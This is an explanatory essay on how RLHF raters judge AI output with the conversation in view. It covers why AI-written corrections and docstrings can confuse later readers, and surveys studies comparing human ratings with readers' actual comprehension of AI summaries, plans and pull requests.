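# Human raters, later readers and reward models: errors from judging AI output inside the conversation

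## How do human ratings become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Raters compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant method of fine-tuning language models on human preferences. Raters usually see the conversation that produced the outputs, but many of the people who later use the outputs do not.

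Suppose a manager is drafting a quarterly report with an AI assistant. The draft says sales grew by 14%, and the manager replies that the right figure is 12%. The assistant rewrites the sentence as "Sales grew by 12%, not 14%." The manager sees at a glance that the correction was made, pastes the sentence into the report and sends it. A week later, a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation reads the report and wonders where the 14% came from.

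The manager is the *requester*, the person in the conversation who asked for the output. The colleague is a *later reader*, someone who uses the text without having seen the conversation. The report is an *artefact*, an output meant to be kept and used elsewhere, as code and summaries often are. The *rater*, who doesn't appear in the story, is someone a developer pays or asks to score outputs or choose between them. The assistant's habits of phrasing come partly from thousands of such choices.

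### From a comparison to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the process for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. It runs like this:

1. The developer gathers prompts. Most of InstructGPT's came from customers using OpenAI's test page, and raters wrote the rest.
2. A model writes several candidate outputs for each prompt. This model has already trained on answers that people wrote by hand.
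3. A rater compares the candidates. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine at a time, because one ranking yields many pairs: 6 from four outputs, 36 from nine. Each pair, with a label for the output the rater preferred, is a *preference pair*.
4. The developer trains a *reward model* on the pairs. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number.
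5. The *policy*, the model that people will actually use, writes outputs for a further set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty for drifting far from the starting model limits how hard the policy can chase the score.

In the last step, the reward model scores outputs in place of the raters, so the policy can learn only from the information in those scores.

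The link between a rater's choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs. Suppose A is "Sales grew by 12%, not 14%" and B is "Sales grew by 12%", and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the rater picked B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the scores towards each other more strongly. Over many similar pairs, the gap settles where the prediction matches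 how often raters choose each kind of output.

The prediction of which answer raters will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scale so that the human-written answers averaged zero. A score of 1.5 therefore predicts raters' preferences only when compared with another answer's score, and does not measure an amount of quality.

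The formula can predict raters' choices well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared predicted with actual choices for reward models at Anthropic. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula's curve very closely, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. According to the paper, the scores predict how often users will prefer an AI model's replies if the raters represent those users well. The raters may not represent later readers, and a calibration test on the raters' own choices would not reveal this.

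Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, making the preferred output in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores an output by how much more probable the policy makes it than the model that training started from. Coyne describes RLHF as four steps (raters rank outputs, then the developer combines the rankings, fits a reward model and runs reinforcement learning) and notes that DPO leaves out the last two. DPO keeps the first two, so if raters favour "12%, not 14%" because they have just read the manager's message, it passes that preference on to the policy as well.

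### What raters see and are asked

The *rating context* is everything a rater sees, plus the question the rater has to answer. Developers have set it up in quite different ways.

InstructGPT's raters saw an instruction and one output on the first screen. They scored the output's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether it failed the task or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. On a second screen they ranked all the outputs. There were about 40 raters, all contractors, and most of the prompts came from other people. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the requester had wanted, and acknowledged that they could guess wrong. Helpfulness to the user came first when raters labelled training data, while truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluations. The published instructions for those evaluations told raters to decide borderline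 cases by imagining themselves as the requester and asking which output they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". Generation, rewriting and summarisation made up 56% of the prompts behind the reward model, so much of what these raters judged was text that somebody could have kept and passed on.

Bai and colleagues gave both roles to the same people. Their crowdworkers chatted with the model about any text task they liked, saw two replies at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The longer instructions asked workers to consider whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me", or to draw out information that would help later on, but workers were mostly left to decide what "helpful" meant. Bai and colleagues did send their regular workers some ideas for tasks, including having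 the model write a piece paragraph by paragraph or requesting "very specific kinds of edits" to what it had written so far. That is almost exactly the manager's situation, and the worker who judged the edit had just asked for it.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompts and rate the replies. Separating the roles could reduce sycophancy, because people who wrote the prompt may reward a reply for agreeing with them. Combining them is more practical, because a live conversation has to continue in real time and somebody has to write the next message. Commercial products have moved toward combining them. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side to choose from, and other services collect a thumbs up or down. In these products, the rater is a user who made the request for a real purpose and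 judges the reply during the conversation.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a detailed recent example of the separated arrangement. The release includes more than 40,000 preference pairs from over 6,400 raters, along with the rating guidelines. The prompts came from collections of real users' chats, but Wang and colleagues replaced the earlier assistant turns with ones written by other models to avoid using ChatGPT's replies. Raters therefore read a finished conversation, 3.5 turns long on average, and judged two versions of its last reply. Under the guidelines, raters evaluate each reply "in the context of the conversation". For part of the clarity score, they look for contradictions with earlier turns and unwarranted changes of style. Overall helpfulness comes first in the ranking, and its top grade goes to replies fully in line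 with the spirit of the prompt's request.

A rater following these guidelines could choose either of the manager's two sentences. Judged against the conversation, "12%, not 14%" is responsive and plainly correct. But irrelevant or redundant information counts as a fault under the same guidelines, and raters who see a tie are instructed to lean slightly towards the shorter reply, so a strict rater could well choose the clean sentence. The guidelines establish that raters judge with the conversation in view, but not how that affects any particular choice.

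Studies from 2026 use the same basic layout with variations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants saw a query and two responses side by side and indicated on a five-point scale which response they would prefer to receive. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters saw the query at the top of the page and made a forced choice between two research reports, which are clear examples of artefacts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a fuller screen, with the query, the candidate answers, reference notes retrieved for checking facts, and an analysis of the searcher's intent written by the policy itself. Raters there score each answer separately on points such as factual grounding and safety before they compare the answers. The extra material should help them catch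 factual errors. It also gives them more knowledge of the request than someone who later reads the answer on its own.

### Readers other than the requester

Some instructions do direct raters to think of a reader who lacks the background. The clearest example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes training a model to summarise Reddit posts. Before comparing two summaries, raters read them without the original post and wrote down what they took them to mean. They then read the post and chose between the summaries. The paper reports that these "naive interpretations" brought out ambiguities that a rater who had read the post first might have missed, though it presents this as an observation about the procedure, not a measured effect on the labels. In a separate scoring task, raters judged how coherent a summary was "on its own",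 and marked it down for coverage if someone reading only the summary, in effect a later reader, would miss important parts of the story.

The guidelines in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) kept a lighter version of this approach. Raters were to judge coherence while "ignoring the passage", and pronouns had to be clear "for a naive reader". Raters therefore had to imagine not knowing the source, whereas Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had withheld it until after the first reading.

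InstructGPT's evaluation instructions mention an "end user", meaning the people whom the task will affect most in the real world. The term appears only in a rule for choosing between outputs that are similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Raters should rank lower the output more likely to hurt the end user, but the rule doesn't cover whether that person can follow the text. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier used a broader question, whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would ultimately use the outputs. This is a real objection to asking raters about later readers at all, since a rater who sees one prompt and a few outputs often doesn't know where the text will be used.

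In HelpSteer3-Preference, the closest thing to an instruction about later readers is a rule for code. Raters with software engineering experience checked whether a snippet had enough comments to be readable and followed established coding style, which both matter most to whoever maintains the code later. The rule may have had an effect. Raters mentioned length or detail in their written reasons for 38% of code pairs, compared with 31% of general ones, and Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments probably caused the difference. But code tasks differ from general ones in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

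*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) shows that a developer can ask raters to judge on another person's behalf. Its six raters read a description of a persona, a coding prompt and two responses, then chose the response that served the persona better. This was an evaluation study and produced no training data. Each persona also represented a type of user, so the raters were still judging on behalf of the person making the request.

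In these few documents, the reader without background gets the most attention when the task is only summarising, and less when the task is helping a user with anything. That pattern may not hold across the industry. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. Companies may well give their raters instructions about later readers that outsiders have never seen.

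The counterpart of the rating context is the *use context*, which is the situation, knowledge and purpose of the person who later uses the output. The two are nearly the same for the manager but differ for the colleague, who has the report, a decision to make and no memory of the number 14. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide how a system should behave. Whether a colleague will understand a sentence is a fact about the colleague, so a rater's preference can only be evidence of it, and asking "which would you rather receive?" is an odd way to collect that evidence. The more closely the rating context resembles the use context, the stronger the evidence is.

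Raters also make more ordinary mistakes, which can be random or systematic. *Random errors*, such as misreading a figure or clicking the wrong button, have no common direction, so they tend to cancel out over many ratings. *Systematic errors* lean the same way across raters, so collecting more ratings only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each pair, kept the three closest to one another, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. This is a sensible defence against a careless rater. But if all five raters preferred "12%, not 14%" because they had just read the manager's complaint, they would agree, and the pair would enter the training data with no sign of a problem.

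## What goes wrong when text written in a conversation is read outside it?

People who write with AI models describe real cases much like the manager's made-up "12%, not 14%". Two come from a comment under *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a 2026 forum post arguing that language models communicate badly given how much else they can do. More than once, the commenter found a mistake in the analysis while editing a document with a model and asked the model to fix it. The model corrected the figure, but it also wrote something like "the result is 10, not 5" into the document and explained the double-counting behind the 5. Readers of the finished document would never have seen the original 5. The commenter had seen this from both Fable, an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's GPT 5.5.

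The same commenter later found a case in a docstring, the description at the top of a Python class or function that other programmers read to learn what it does. The old docstring included a warning that only the first step of a data-analysis pipeline worked so far. The new one began "All 8 steps run end-to-end".

The table shows both cases next to versions a later reader could follow. Those versions are illustrations, and the detail about customers is invented because the commenter didn't say what the old calculation had counted twice.

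| Earlier text | What the AI wrote | A version for a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| A result of 5, which counted some items twice | "The result is 10, not 5", plus the reason the 5 was wrong | "The result is 10. A customer with two accounts counts once." |
| A note that only step 1 of the pipeline worked | "All 8 steps run end-to-end" | "Runs the pipeline in eight steps and writes the combined scores to scores.npy." |

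Both of the AI's sentences are true, so neither a fact-check nor a software test would flag them, but their implications can mislead a later reader. A reader who sees "Not 5" will assume that somebody claimed it was 5 and may look for that claim. "All 8 steps run" answers the question "Is it finished yet?", which a newcomer to the file has no reason to ask. The newcomer might instead wonder whether another mode runs only a few of the steps.

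Deleting the history isn't always the right fix. The next analyst could easily make the same double-counting mistake, so the rewritten version keeps the warning but states it as a fact about the data. If the manager had already sent out a draft with the wrong number, a correction would have to mention that number. Whether "10, not 5" is a fault depends on how the text will be used, which readers can't tell from the sentence alone.

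The post also gives examples of phrases that were unclear even inside the conversation, such as "3-submission backtest budget" and "end-of-episode parallelization". Each time, the requester had to write back to ask what the model meant. A commenter guessed at the meaning of both phrases, reading the backtest budget as a complicated kind of rate limit. Requesters catch invented labels like these because the labels confuse them too, but they understand "10, not 5" and have no reason to object to it.

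### Today's reviewer and next year's maintainer

Programmers had a version of this problem before they had AI models. They can explain a change to shared code in comments inside the code or in the description attached to a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it goes in. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than 30 years, distinguishes the two in Microsoft's *The comments that go into code* (2026), a blog post from August. He calls the description "an exercise in persuasive writing". It has to convince today's reviewer, so it covers the problem, the fix, the evidence that the fix works and the rejected designs. Comments are for people who will work on the code long after the review and need to know things like how to call a function correctly.

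Chen's test cases come from pull requests he has reviewed. In one, the programmer reported having checked every call to a function and found only one that passed the wrong flag. The reviewer needs to know this, because the obvious question is whether other callers make the same mistake. A code comment saying the same thing would be out of date as soon as somebody added another call.

Another programmer wrote that a component, which Chen renames Doodad, "will take advantage of" a new feature. Someone who read those words in a code comment years later would likely think that Doodad still hadn't started using the feature, and that the feature could be safely removed once Doodad stopped needing it. By then, other components might have come to depend on it. Chen thinks the fact is worth keeping in the code, but rewrites it in the past tense, saying that the feature "was initially added for the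 benefit of" Doodad.

Chen's last example is the closest to the docstring. A programmer adds a function to replace an old one and puts this comment on the new one: "When all clients have migrated to the new function, keep this." The comment makes sense to someone who has just read the pull request, but to anyone else it is an instruction to do nothing. Chen recommends putting a comment on the old function instead, telling maintainers to delete it once all clients have migrated.

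Reviewers usually look at a diff, which shows removed lines next to added ones. In the diff, "All 8 steps run" comes straight after "Currently only step 1" and makes sense. Code review is the normal safeguard against bad comments, but the removed line gives the reviewer the context that hides the fault. A rater who has just read the conversation probably misses such faults for the same reason.

Chen's post is about programmers in general and doesn't mention AI. The only connection to AI on the page is one reader's impression, given in a comment, that AI coding tools, or at least Claude, handle this very badly unless told otherwise.

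The division between the two audiences also varies by workplace. A second reader of the post points out that some organisations use the description as the permanent record of the change. GitLab's *Code comments*, the company's guide for its own programmers, limits most comments to three lines of prose. Longer explanations go in the description, where later readers can find them through the code's history. GitLab tells programmers to assume that the next reader has "no context and limited time". So a description may serve both today's reviewer and someone looking for a bug two years later. Similarly, Chen says titles should be specific enough for a person tracing a fault to see which changes matter. A model given only the request lacks the information to identify which of these readers will see its text.

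### What developers tell their models

Google had given its coding tool a rule like Chen's a year before he published his post. Gemini CLI, which lets a model edit files and run commands from a terminal, came out in June 2025 with a long system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. In *Gemini CLI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its rule on comments, which ends: "NEVER talk to the user or describe your changes through comments." Under the full prompt, which Willison posted as *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, the model must also keep replies under three lines where practical and not summarize a change unless the user asks. These rules left the model few places to explain itself, which may be one reason Google had to explicitly forbid it from doing so in comments.

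Anthropic used to tell its coding tool, Claude Code, to write no comments by default and to keep any comment or docstring to one short line. *Doing Tasks*, a page from an unofficial copy of the tool's instructions, has a fuller version marked for internal users. It bars comments that mention the current task or fix, because those "belong in the PR description" and go stale as the code changes. It allows a comment only if removing it would "confuse a future reader". If the copy is accurate, Anthropic was already asking the model to write comments for later readers.

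Rules like these are indirect evidence. Google probably put "NEVER" in capitals because its model had done what the rule forbids, but the rule doesn't show how often the model did it or why. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) suggests what behaviour might have led to odd lines in coding tools' prompts, and calls its explanations conjectures.

Anthropic's guides for customers are better evidence, because they describe the behaviour directly. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after a long session the model can produce text that is hard to follow, including "references to thinking the user never saw". It suggests telling the model to write its final summary as "a re-grounding, not a continuation of your working thread" and to drop any vocabulary it built up along the way. The confused reader here is the person who requested the work. Someone who sets an AI agent to work in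 the evening and reads the result the next morning didn't watch the work happen, so they read the last message much as a later reader would.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives the closest official description of the "10, not 5" habit. It says the model "narrates corrections to its earlier statements more than prior models do", and it offers an instruction telling the model to mention a correction only if the error would change the user's code, conclusions or decisions. This advice is about what the model tells the user during a conversation. The habit seems likely to carry over into documents, but Anthropic doesn't report on that.

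Other evidence from Anthropic points the opposite way. In July 2026 the company announced that it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the strict comment rule had been wrong for some tasks, since users have their own preferences and very complex code may need a long comment. Anthropic had kept the rule anyway because older models' comments "would be incorrect in many cases" without it. Newer models have better judgement, so Anthropic now prompts them to write code that "reads like the surrounding code" and to match its comment density, naming and idiom.

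This is good evidence that newer models write fewer bad comments, but weaker evidence that they write for later readers. Anthropic found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", but doesn't say whether those evaluations graded comments. The docstring would pass a test of whether the program works. It would also satisfy the new instruction, because it is about as long as the text it replaced and in the same style. The Fable 5 guide still lists "comments that narrate what the next line does" among the things the model can produce without further instruction.

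Later guides suggest a partial improvement. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* omits the warning about unseen thinking and credits the newer model with "little unexplained jargon", though its prose is sometimes denser. But the guide still suggests asking for a closing recap that "stands on its own", for a reader who sees only the last message. It also advises developers to tell the model if their product hides the output of its commands. Otherwise the model might make the same mistake about what the reader can see, and run a command to "show" the user something that never appears on the user's screen. For Fable 5.2, the index in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "final reports" among the differences from earlier models, without indicating whether they got better or worse.

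### Agents' pull requests, measured

Pull requests matter here because agents now write many of them. In notes on a conversation with the Claude Code team, Willison reports that Anthropic's Slack-based agent produces 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Many pull requests are also public, so researchers can study them in bulk.

The most relevant comparison is Pham and Ghaleb's *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). They collected 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 from people, then drew random samples of 647 agent and 571 human pull requests to analyze the writing. They examined commit messages, which are short notes that each accompany one saved set of changes, and pull request descriptions, which cover all the commits in a proposal.

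Pham and Ghaleb scored commit messages by having a model write its own message from the code change alone, then measuring how close the real message was to it in meaning. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents' messages and 0.68 for people's. GPT-4o graded the messages out of ten and gave agents a median of 4 and people a median of 2. People's descriptions, however, were closer to their own commit messages, with a similarity of 0.88 against 0.86 for agents. That difference was statistically significant, but its effect size was only about 0.04, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for the two commit-message results.

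Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual changes precisely but struggle to combine them into a coherent account. They may be right, but their measure, which compares a description with the commit messages, is not well suited to showing this. A description that followed Chen's advice and included rejected designs and evidence of testing could score lower for covering things no commit message mentions. The median agent pull request also contained only one commit, so there was nothing to combine.

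"All 8 steps now run" would be a good commit message, because people read commit messages to find out what changed. It would probably score well on the commit-message similarity measure for the same reason. But the AI put it in a docstring, where it is out of place. Agents could therefore be better than people at describing changes and still leave comments that later readers can't follow.

Other studies of agents' pull requests also don't examine how later readers understand the descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions generally match their code changes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) is about descriptions that don't match the code. A mismatch is a more serious fault than a true sentence that assumes context the reader lacks, but it is a different one.

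Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, come closer by examining how reviewers responded to the same 33,596 pull requests. Reviews tended to be faster when descriptions were well structured. OpenAI's Codex, the only agent to use headings and lists often, had 82.6% of its pull requests accepted, compared with 43% for GitHub Copilot. Watanabe and colleagues note that simpler changes or better code could explain the association. Acceptance is also a doubtful sign of clear writing, because the median Codex pull request was settled in 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, which is hardly enough time for a stranger to study the description.

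These agents' pull requests all date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the models in the forum comments, so they are a poor guide to current models. The scores measure how similar texts are or what reviewers did. Nobody tested what a person without the background understood from the text.

### Why might models write this way?

Nothing so far shows that ratings cause the problem. The anecdotes and the developers' instructions establish only that models sometimes write for a reader who has seen the whole conversation. The articulacy post presents its explanations as an outsider's hypotheses, and its author admits to having no evidence that models assume a shared context, only that "this is how it feels".

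One hypothesis is that models leave out necessary background because of how they are graded. According to *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, and let it read the entire session. A message that omits necessary background then loses no points, because the judge has already read that background. After millions of such episodes, a model might well come to write as though every reader had seen the session. Human raters who read the whole conversation before judging its last reply would create a similar incentive.

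This argument explains why training might fail to remove the habit, but not where the habit came from. Training on ratings would have produced it only if judges preferred "12%, not 14%" to a plain "12%", and the post has no data on that. One commenter suggests showing the judge only a random fragment of the text. Comparing models trained with and without such a judge could test the hypothesis.

The post also suggests that models learn to write for the subagents they delegate work to, the models that grade them, and their own later selves, which continue a long task from a summary. This could explain the invented labels and clipped shorthand. It explains "10, not 5" less well, because a subagent that starts without the session's history would find the 5 as confusing as a person would. Practice at briefing such a subagent should teach a model to supply background. Summaries written for a later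 self are a more plausible source. In the Fable 5.1 guide, Anthropic suggests instructing the model to record in these summaries the options it tried or set aside, and why. The superseded 5 belongs in such a summary, and a model with a lot of practice at writing them might carry the habit into documents, though no one has shown that this happens.

Uncertainty about the user is a simpler explanation. A model can't tell how closely the requester has followed the session, so it has to guess how much to repeat. This fits the confusing final messages and Anthropic's advice to tell the model what the user's screen hides. But it doesn't fit the docstring. There was very little uncertainty about that file's later readers, since almost anyone who opens it in a year won't have seen the conversation.

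The commenter who supplied the docstring blames weak modelling of readers. Models could be unable to work out what a stranger would know, or they could be able to but not do so by default. The evidence favours the second explanation. Anthropic reports that a few sentences of instruction reduce the problem in Fable 5, though it gives no figures. Another commenter gets much better results by having the model look up a style guide before writing for outsiders. If a reminder is enough to change the writing, the model must already have at least some of the ability.

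The default may come from people. The misplaced explanations Chen collected came from real pull requests, and GitLab wouldn't need its rule if programmers always wrote with strangers in mind. Models train on a lot of human code and documentation, and could have picked up the fault there before any rater or AI judge was involved. Judges who see the whole session would then have had no reason to correct it. This combination seems the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

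The articulacy post gives most emphasis to a more practical obstacle: clear writing is hard to specify and even harder to verify. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but has no equally easy way to find out whether a stranger will understand its comments.

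## Do ratings predict what later readers understand or can use?

A developer can test whether strangers understand a text by asking some of them to read it and answer questions. Asking a rater which of two texts is better is faster, so reward models learn from ratings. This would do little harm if people reliably gave the best ratings to the texts that informed them best. A few studies have measured both ratings and understanding, and their results conflict.

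### Medical summaries with equal ratings

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. The researchers took 50 biomedical journal abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt for each. One prompt had no special goal, four each had a single goal (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), and the last combined all four. The readers were 150 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, none with medical training.

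Each worker read a summary and answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results. The worker then rated the summary from 1 to 5 for simplicity and coherence. After the summary disappeared, the worker wrote down whatever they could remember. Finally, the summary reappeared alongside the original abstract, and the worker rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it added useful background.

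None of the six AI versions was rated significantly higher than the human summaries on any quality, and only one was rated significantly lower, on background. But workers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human summary, though the paper's text doesn't give the size of the gap. In the memory test, some AI versions did slightly but not significantly better than the human summaries. The discussion section states that recall also favoured the human summaries, but the paper's results don't support this.

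Readability formulas, which use measures like word and sentence length, were misleading. They scored all six AI versions as easier to read than the human summaries, but the version that GPT-4 wrote for simplicity got the lowest simplicity ratings of all.

The ratings did predict comprehension, but only weakly. Among the more careful workers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with accuracy 3.7 to 4.8 percentage points higher, which is at most about a seventh of one question. Faithfulness ratings were the best predictor. This is compatible with the main result, because a worker can tell that one summary made more sense than another, and do better on its questions, while workers as a group fail to notice that GPT-4's summaries inform them less well than human-written ones. A reward model trained on these ratings would probably learn something about comprehension, but the ratings would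 give it little basis for favouring the human summaries.

Guo and colleagues compared human and AI summaries using all 1,346 complete responses, though only 459 passed a stricter filter for attention and working time. Workers who called themselves experts on a topic got all three questions wrong in about half of their responses, so some of them probably weren't reading. Noise like this can hide a real difference in ratings, so one may exist even if the measured difference isn't statistically significant.

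The questions may also have favored the human summaries. Another AI model, Llama 3, wrote the questions and people checked them, but the methods section doesn't specify whether Llama worked from the abstract or the human summary. If it used the human summary, the answers were bound to be in that version and might have been missing from the others. Each worker also saw only one version of a given summary, while raters who produce preference pairs see two outputs together and might notice a difference that these workers missed.

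Even so, the result is relevant because these workers were in the same position as later readers. They hadn't seen GPT-4's prompt, and they rated the text's simplicity just after trying to answer questions about it. If their ratings didn't show a real difference in comprehension, then hiding the conversation from raters won't be enough to make ratings reflect what readers learn.

### Court opinions, where ratings and comprehension agreed

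Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*, found the opposite in a July 2023 survey of 120 people, half of them without a college degree. Each person read about five US Supreme Court cases from a set of 15. For each case, the survey randomly showed either a GPT-4 summary at a seventh-grade reading level or a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia.

Two questions tested comprehension. One asked which area of law the case concerned, but 96% of answers were right, which left little room for a difference between the summaries. The other asked which way the court had decided, such as for or against abortion rights, and guessing would get 50% right. People who read GPT-4's summaries got about 80% right, 10.7 percentage points more than people who read Justia's. Readers also rated GPT-4's summaries as clearer, more often thought they had the right level of detail,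 and were more willing to send them to a friend. The gains in clarity and willingness to share were larger among people without a degree.

One of these popular summaries has a problem similar to "12%, not 14%". The prompt told GPT-4 to define any legal jargon and gave four examples: penumbras, incorporation, Miranda rights and strict scrutiny. GPT-4's summary of *Gonzales v. Carhart*, a 2007 abortion case, ends by defining those four terms, although it uses none of them elsewhere. It explains penumbras as the shadows "you see during an eclipse". Anyone who had seen the prompt would know why the definitions were there, but the survey's readers hadn't seen it. A legal professional had read all the summaries and was satisfied with them. Ash and colleagues don't report ratings for each case, so we can't tell whether the definitions bothered readers.

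Ratings and comprehension agreed here but not in the medical study. The human-written texts are a more likely explanation than the model, since both studies used GPT-4. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, Justia's summaries scored about 30, a level suited to university graduates, while GPT-4's scored 65, or plain English. Ash and colleagues were in effect comparing a hard text with an easy one, whereas the human summaries in the medical study were already meant for lay readers.

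The tests also differed. Ash and colleagues tested whether readers knew which side won, which is the gist of a court case, whereas Guo and colleagues asked about details such as a study's methods. The legal prompt also told GPT-4 to persuade readers that the court was right, which makes it hard to miss which side the court took. Ash and colleagues used legal knowledge to revise that prompt repeatedly, to fix faults they had seen in earlier summaries.

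Perhaps people notice words they don't know but not information a text leaves out. Their ratings would then reflect Justia's jargon but not whatever GPT-4's medical summaries lacked. This is only a guess, and one of Guo and colleagues' results counts against it. Workers who had the full abstract next to the summary still rated the human and AI versions about equally informative. Guo and colleagues say they don't know what made the human summaries easier to learn from.

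Other comparisons of specialist text with a simpler AI version look more like the legal study. In the largest, a Google study called *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested 4,563 people on 31 difficult passages, either in the original or as simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash. People who read the simplified version gave correct answers 48.2% of the time, compared with 44.3% for those who read the original, and rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale.

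Readers' accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points on medical papers and by between 3.5 and 5.5 points in finance, law and computing. But their confidence in their answers rose significantly in nearly all the subjects, including biology and literature, for which the paper highlights no gain in accuracy. Simpler text may therefore make people feel that they understand more even where they learn little from it, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

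*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports larger gains from a GPT-4 letter written to be accessible to hospital patients. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 with the AI letter and 2 with the conventional one. Among 791 medical and nursing students, the medians were 4 and 3. The researchers assigned letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is weaker than randomisation but unlikely to explain a gap that large. As in the legal study, the AI had a clear advantage because the conventional letter wasn't optimised for lay readers.

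In *ReLay* (2026), a newer study of medical summaries, 50 people read human-written summaries and AI summaries that they could tailor interactively. The paper refers to an "interactive benefit" for comprehension. It also found that people who trusted journals more tended to give higher ratings but gained less from the interactive version. That link may be due to chance, since the study made multiple comparisons without correcting for their number, but it illustrates how ratings can reflect attitudes unrelated to what a person has learned. Because readers tailored the AI summaries themselves, the results don't show how well someone would understand a summary tailored to another person's questions.

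### When studies only ask readers whether they understood

Many studies do not test comprehension. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked people from other sciences to compare summaries of computer-science papers with versions simplified by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Readers chose the AI version as easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements and as simpler in 70. They were less sure which version sounded more natural, and called it a tie in 42 judgements.

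These numbers show that readers liked the simplified versions, but the study didn't test their comprehension. Readers also had both versions on screen. Someone who has just read "computational lexicon" in the original can easily tell what the AI's "computer-based dictionary" means, but someone with only the simplified version might picture an ordinary dictionary on a computer. The original summary helps readers understand the simplified one, just as a conversation helps a rater understand the AI's output.

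When Im and Färber asked computer scientists to edit the AI summaries, the editors often put technical terms back, including "computational lexicon", which suggests that the easier version had lost something. No one from the target audience read the edited versions, so it is unclear whether the restored terms would have helped or hindered them. Im and Färber report their preference counts without a significance test and describe the annotations as perceived difficulty.

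*Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* also measured patients' opinions of the text rather than their understanding of it. Its 61 patients each read a radiology report and an AI-written summary of it, without knowing which was which. They rated the summaries as much more comprehensible, by 1.19 points for simple cases and 1.60 for complex ones. Patients may well have understood the summaries better, since radiology reports are written for doctors. But in Guo and colleagues' data, such opinions only weakly predicted the answers people gave.

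The number of follow-up questions is closer to a measure of use, because a patient who understands a report should need to ask fewer. For the simple reports, the number fell only slightly with the AI summary, and the change wasn't significant.

### Plans and code that people had to use

Using an output is often a stricter test than answering questions about it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. The researchers recorded 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans to check whether people preferred the plans that led to right answers.

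Preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped. Users did about equally well with plans they preferred and plans they didn't, so the mismatch wasn't due to different plans suiting different people. Preferences were strongly linked to surface features such as how short a plan was and how closely its wording matched the question, neither of which predicted success.

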